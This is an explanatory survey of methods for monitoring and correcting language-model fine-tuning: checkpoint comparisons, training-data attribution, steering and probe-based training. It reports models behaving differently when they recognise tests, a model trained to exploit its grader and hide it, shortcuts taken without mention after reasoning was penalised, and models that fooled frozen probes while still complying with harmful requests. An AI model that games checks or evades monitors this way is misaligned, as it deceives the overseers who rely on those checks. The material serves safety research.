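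One question per category could replace hundreds of test prompts at each LoRA checkpoint. But Yoshida and colleagues trained on finished models, and early checkpoints usually differ less from the base model. Fluent reports can also be false, and one earlier adapter needed an extra round of preference training to reduce the invented changes in its reports. A report is best treated as a reason to run the tests for that category.

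### Snapshot comparisons in system cards

Some developers have applied these methods to their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model and its safety tests, compares an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. The researchers trained an SAE on one post-training checkpoint and confirmed that it reconstructed other checkpoints' activations about equally well. They then ranked the features by how much their average activation on several sets of prompts had risen.

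On prompts designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those whose activations had risen most. For one set of these prompts, the researchers measured activations only on the prompt, so the model's own remarks about being tested couldn't explain the rise. On ordinary pretraining documents, the features changed very little. Two features that had fallen were associated with harmful AI personas and with attempts to make a model act as a misaligned AI.

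Anthropic concluded that the final model represented test scenarios as artificial more strongly than the early checkpoint did. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, so the researchers steered the model away from these representations and repeated the tests. In some scenarios the model then showed more misaligned behaviour, mostly by complying with harmful requests or going along with a leading situation. Even in the worst case, it was no more misaligned on these measures than its predecessors, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic attributes part, but not all, of the model's apparent improvement over them to its awareness of being tested.

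The steering experiment is stronger evidence than the list of features, because people picked out the features that seemed relevant from top-ten lists that also included features for colons in data files and fragments of words. The prompts for one of the test sets also closely resembled prompts used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise that kind of scenario. With only two checkpoints, the comparison can't show when the change began or which part of post-training caused it.

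A second method in the system card needs no SAE. It exaggerates the difference between two checkpoints by changing the logits before each token is chosen:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{final}} - \ell_{\text{earlier}})$$

If a token's logit rose from 1 to 2 during training, setting $\alpha$ to 1 amplifies that increase and makes the logit 3. The amplified model said more often than the final model that it was being tested, and it often said so sooner. It was also blunter with users who got facts wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign that reducing sycophancy too far could make a model rude. Amplification can thus reveal a tendency that would otherwise be too rare to see in a few hundred answers.

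For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored training more directly. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the model's system card, the researchers trained an SAE on a post-training checkpoint and found features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". They used activations at the 99th percentile to select reinforcement learning transcripts for closer inspection. This works well for choosing what to read, but a cut-off recalculated for each checkpoint would always flag about 1 per cent of transcripts, even if the behaviour became ten times as common. To follow a trend, researchers would need to fix the cut-off at an early checkpoint and count how many later transcripts exceed it.

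Researchers also typically begin this kind of search by finding transcripts with concerning behaviour, then look for the features active in them, according to Der, Kamath and Thompson in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*. Those features can help to find further cases, including some in which the model's text shows no sign of the behaviour.

Comparing checkpoints from the end of each training stage can narrow down which stage a problem came from. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend examined a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its grader and conceal this. The features associated with deflecting questions did not appear after the model was trained to exploit the flaws, but only after the last stage, in which it practised resisting attempts to make it confess. The finding comes from a single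 model built to deceive, but a developer who found the same pattern would know which stage's data to examine first.

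## Correcting a training run on the strength of an explanation

When a monitor raises an alarm during fine-tuning, the developer has to decide what to change. If a small part of the training data caused the problem, the developer can remove that data. If the data also teaches something useful, it may be better to keep it and change how the network learns from it. Some researchers also train the network on the output of an interpretability tool, although this can make the tool less reliable for checking the network.

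### Tracing a warning to training examples

Every gradient step uses particular training examples, so it is possible to estimate how much each one changed a later answer. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which does this with saved checkpoints. Let $\ell$ be the loss on a single example. A gradient step on training example $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(\theta, z)$. This lowers the loss on another example $z'$ by roughly $\eta$ times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. TracIn adds up these amounts over the checkpoints:

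$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla\ell(\theta_i, z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_i, z')$$

A positive score means that training on $z$ lowered the loss on $z'$. To investigate an alarm, a developer can use one of the model's bad answers as $z'$. The highest-scoring training examples are then those that most increased the probability of that answer.

Suppose a network has two parameters and two saved checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the step size is 0.1, and the gradients are (2, −1) for the training example and (3, 1) for the bad answer. Their dot product is 5, and multiplying it by the step size gives 0.5. At the second, the step size is 0.05, and the gradients are (1, 1) and (−2, 0). Their dot product is −2, which gives −0.1. The total is 0.4, so the training example made the bad answer more probable overall, although its effect had reversed by the second checkpoint.

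Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn on small photographs in ten classes, after changing 10 per cent of the training labels to plausible wrong ones. They ranked every training picture by its influence on its own loss. This influence tends to be high for mislabelled pictures because they are outliers. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, while two other methods found less than half. Attribution maps had been almost no help with mislabelled training data in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment.

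Different checkpoints also revealed different mistakes. The 30th revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and the 150th more trucks, probably because the network learns some classes earlier than others. Checkpoints saved after the loss has levelled off add little because the gradients are tiny by then.

TracIn's formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use more complicated optimisers. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) finds that ignoring the actual training configuration is the main source of error in such methods. Further error depends on the step size and the length of the run.

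### The part of a training image behind an error

A list of influential pictures leaves open which part of each picture mattered. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* finds the relevant region in two steps. It first measures the influence of training image $x$ on test image $x'$ by the cosine similarity of their gradients, then calculates how that similarity would change with each pixel of the training image:

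$$S(x, x') = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x),\;\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x')\big), \qquad \text{map} = \nabla_x\,S(x, x')$$

In one case, a fine-tuned network misclassified a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training images were one of a Dalmatian and one of a dog beside a sheep. The map marked the dog in the second image.

The method can also reveal a shortcut that is missing from the test image. The researchers added a red square to the training pictures of sheep but not to those of cows, and the network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. GradCAM highlighted the sheep in such a test picture because there was no square. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and their maps highlighted the square. This addresses the hospital-tag problem described earlier.

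To check the maps, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring 20 per cent of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the data set's average and took one training step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20 per cent. The evidence on actual debugging consists of a few examples, but a developer could apply the same calculation at any checkpoint.

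### An exact account of a run

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, replace TracIn's approximation with an exact sum. Their method covers AdamW, an optimiser that many developers use for language models. Between two steps, the parameters move a short distance in a straight line. Averaging the output's gradient along that line and multiplying it by the movement gives the exact change in the output, by the same reasoning as integrated gradients. The movement is itself a sum of contributions from training examples and weight decay, so the final output is

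$$f_{\theta_N}(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) - \sum_{s} g_s(x)\cdot\Big(\sum_k u_s(x_k) + r_s\Big)$$

Here $g_s(x)$ is the averaged gradient at step $s$, $u_s(x_k)$ is the part of the update due to training example $k$, and $r_s$ is the part due to weight decay. Each dot product is a sum over parameters, so one can also break the total down by layer.

Eichin and colleagues approximate the average gradient using a limited number of points. The sum reproduced every classification by three small networks when they used 100 points, but only 75 per cent of those by a transformer that did modular addition when they used 10. A full set of scores has one number for every combination of step, parameter, training example and output, so for larger models the researchers add up many scores early and skip most steps. They analysed a language model with 1.7 billion parameters using 37 pretraining checkpoints. Early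 improvement came mainly from its feed-forward layers, and attention layers contributed more after about step 60,000.

The contributions add up exactly, but they don't reliably predict what would happen if a developer removed an example. In a first test, the scores did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than a third method, and none of the methods did well.

### Why order matters

An example's effect also depends on what the network sees afterwards. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask how the final loss on $z'$ would change if $z$ were missing from one particular step $s$, with all later batches the same. Their approximation is

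$$\ell(\theta_T', z') - \ell(\theta_T, z') \approx \eta_s\,\nabla\ell(\theta_T, z')^\top\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_k H_k)\right]\nabla\ell(\theta_s, z)$$

where $\theta_T$ is the actual final model, $\theta_T'$ is the one without $z$ at that step, and $H_k$ describes the curvature of the loss on batch $k$. The product in brackets shows how later training changes the original effect. With one parameter and $\eta_k H_k = 0.05$ at every step, each later step multiplies the effect by 0.95. About 36 per cent of it remains after 20 steps and less than 1 per cent after 100.

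In a real network, the effect fades most quickly if later examples teach the same thing. Wang and colleagues give the example that an early text on quantum computing has less influence on the final model if many similar texts follow. They also measured average influence in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. It was high very briefly at the start, low for a long period, and then rose gradually towards the end. A fine-tuning run starts from a trained network, so it may not have the same early peak.

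### What a run owes to an example, and what removal would do

Suppose a false claim appears twice in the training data. The first copy lowers the loss on the false answer by 0.9, and the second lowers it by another 0.1. The model learns the claim mostly from the first copy, but if the developer had removed that copy, the model would have learned it from the second, and the final loss would have been only 0.1 higher. TracIn estimates how much each example contributed during the actual run, so a developer who deletes only the top-scoring example may see almost no improvement.

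The effect of removal also depends on what stays fixed. Biderman and colleagues distinguish between reshuffling the data and retraining, which gives an average over possible new runs, and keeping the data order of this particular run. They complain that researchers often confuse the two. Reshuffling is more useful for planning the next data set, while keeping the order is more useful for finding out why the current model misbehaves.

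Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, predict the effect of removal on one particular run. They give each training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and keep the starting parameters and data order fixed. They then differentiate the final output through the entire training process, which shows how it would respond to a small change in each weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the cost as comparable to that of training, and the result gives predictions for every possible subset of the data:

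$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}(w_i - 1)$$

If the derivatives of the loss are 0.02 for one example and −0.05 for another, removing both should change the loss by −0.02 + 0.05 = 0.03.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 per cent subsets from the instruction data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, retrained the model each time, and compared the actual losses with their predictions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. On an image network, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. The method requires training in which small changes to the weights have predictable effects, so a developer may have to alter the training procedure first. The effect of removing a concentrated group of similar bad examples could also be harder to predict than that of removing a random 1 per cent.

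Reinforcement learning adds another complication, because the model generates its own training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that most attribution methods assume that removing an example would leave later data unchanged. If one rewarded answer led the model to produce a thousand similar ones, removing that answer could prevent the others too.

### Removing data or going back

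Removing influential data can also damage other abilities. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues scored documents by their influence on toxic text from a small Pythia model. Dropping the top 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Dropping half reduced it by 33 per cent, but made perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, 21 per cent worse. Performance on a test of predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13 per cent.

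The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd words in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then suppressed learning from only about 2 per cent of the tokens, chosen from dense clusters of high scores. This cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. Matlin and colleagues note that a simple classifier for toxic words might do as well with less compute. These experiments concern pretraining, but a fine-tuning data set could also mix useful and harmful material within one document.

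Matlin and colleagues also warn that an example's past contribution is a poor guide to its future value. A model that has learned something from a document may gain little from seeing it again. Removing a bad example from later epochs doesn't reverse its earlier effect on the weights, so the developer may need to restart from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on it.

The simplest correction is to stop training and use an earlier checkpoint, since a model may learn its task before it becomes misaligned. One reasonable rule is to choose the least harmful checkpoint among those that keep, say, 95 per cent of the model's general ability. The developer should then test that checkpoint on new prompts, because the lowest of thirty noisy harmfulness scores is probably low partly by luck.

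### Learning less from the same data

When a harmful trait and a useful skill occur in the same examples, removing the examples loses both. A developer can instead supply the trait artificially during training, for example with a prompt that asks for bad behaviour, so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. Suppose a bad answer has a probability of 0.01 under the normal prompt and 0.20 under this "inoculation prompt". The loss on that answer falls from 4.6 to 1.6, which leaves less loss for training to reduce by changing the weights. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this effect "explaining away". The developer removes the inoculation prompt after training.

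Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, does the same thing with a persona vector. During training, it changes the activations $h$ at one layer to

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,e$$

where $e$ is a direction such as "evil" and $\alpha$ is the strength. If the training answers are easiest to predict when the activation along this direction is 2, training would normally change the weights to produce that 2. Steering supplies it from outside, and the developer turns it off before deployment.

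In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared this with other defences on code, legal, medical and security data. They wanted a method that prevented broad misalignment but still let the model learn its narrow task and unrelated harmless ones. The table gives their overall ratings.

| Defence during training | Prevents broad misalignment | Learns harmless tasks | Learns the narrow task | Stays coherent |
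|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for departing from the original model's outputs | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Steering towards "evil" | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Inoculation prompt | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Random harmless examples mixed in | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selected harmless examples mixed in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Steering worked very well in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it could stop a model from learning its task at all. A model trained this way has to produce its own answers while steered, which may leave it few good ones to learn from.

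For the best defence overall, which didn't use the model's activations, Kaczér and colleagues selected harmless examples on which deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than the aligned one. If the losses are 1.5 and 1.0 on one example and 2.2 and 2.0 on another, the relative gaps are 50 and 10 per cent, so the first example is the better choice. They also left out refusals, which had made the model's ordinary answers less coherent.

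Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, takes the opposite approach to steering. It removes the unwanted concept from the activations during training. For one direction $u$ of length one,

$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

so with $u = (0, 1)$, an activation of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). The network has to fit the data without using that direction.

In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Riché, Tan and colleagues tested both approaches in nine experiments. Each data set taught one desired and one undesired trait, such as answering in French and broad misalignment. This makes the comparison fairer, because a method that simply prevents learning would lose the desired trait too. Among the existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompts gave the best compromises, while concept ablation did worse on average. But the results varied greatly between experiments,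 and the confidence intervals were wide.

Their own method trains a LoRA adapter on the undesired trait alone, keeps it attached and frozen while a second adapter learns the task, and then discards the first adapter. It did well even in three experiments where a prompt couldn't make the model show the undesired trait in advance, while steering succeeded in two of them. Another side effect of inoculation prompts was that similar prompts could bring back the suppressed trait after training. The simplest version of the new method caused fewer and weaker problems of this kind, but it kept less of the desired trait than steering did.

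### Features as rewards

A developer can also use an internal feature as the training signal. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this to reduce false claims by Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model. One probe locates factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to maintain, retract or correct it. Further probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely.

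The researchers trained the probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search. Using Gemini to score the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 for the probes.

The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors before any correction. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections made about 31 per cent fewer false claims, so much of the benefit didn't require training on the probes.

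Prasad and colleagues checked for some obvious ways the model could score well without becoming more accurate. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, and its results on most standard tests hardly changed. The largest fall was 2 percentage points, on a test of general knowledge. The evaluation used the same grading procedure as the probes' training data, although the researchers also checked results by hand.

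During training, the reward probes read the activations of the frozen original model as it processed text written by the model being trained. The model being trained could therefore affect its reward only through what it wrote. Prasad and colleagues say this was enough in their experiment but might fail with further optimisation.

### Training against probes that keep changing

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models directly on their own activations. At each step, the model writes answers and a probe gives each token's activation a score $z(h)$, which is positive if the activation looks harmful or dishonest. With $K$ probes, the loss is

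$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of answer tokens and $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises departures from the original model on ordinary requests. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and one with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing.

The researchers compared frozen probes with probes that they updated after every change to the model. The harmfulness experiments used two models that readily complied with harmful requests. With frozen probes, probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimising against a fixed detector can lower the detector's loss without changing the behaviour. Updated probes reduced harmfulness substantially, with little loss of general ability.

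However, the resulting models explicitly refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests. Instead, they often treated a harmful request as a harmless one, such as a question about cooking, or produced broken text. The probe loss only penalises certain activations, so it gives the model no example of a good refusal.

The results for honesty were cleaner. On 100 prompts that pressure a model to contradict its own beliefs, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. The answers stayed coherent, and the model often challenged false premises. But the researchers selected checkpoints by their score on this test, so the improvement is probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

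### Whether this spoils the tool as a check

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should never train on interpretability signals, and called doing so "the most forbidden technique". If a model learns to avoid triggering a detector while still misbehaving, the training has failed to correct the misbehavior and the developer can no longer rely on the detector to reveal it. Neel Nanda, who led the grokking study described earlier, argued in 2026 that research on using model internals in training is reasonable.

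Google described a real case of this kind in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this case to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The case involves written text, so it doesn't show that activations would respond the same way.

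The probe study is the main counterevidence. After training the model against updated probes, the researchers fitted linear probes from scratch and tested them on 250 held-out examples of each class. The figures are AUCs.

| Model and property | Before training | After training against one linear probe | After training against 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
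| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

New probes could therefore detect both properties almost as well after training as before. But new probes could also detect harmfulness in the models trained against frozen probes, and those models still complied with harmful requests. A high AUC shows that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text, but not that it behaves well. Fitting a new probe also requires labelled examples of the problem, which a developer won't have for a behaviour nobody has noticed.

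A sensible precaution is to keep some checks out of training. A developer could train against one set of probes and reserve others, fitted to different examples, for testing. If scores on the training probes improve while scores on the reserved probes or behavioural tests do not change, the model is probably learning to satisfy the training probes. The reserved checks become less useful each time the developer uses them to choose a checkpoint, because repeated selection also favours models that happen to pass them.
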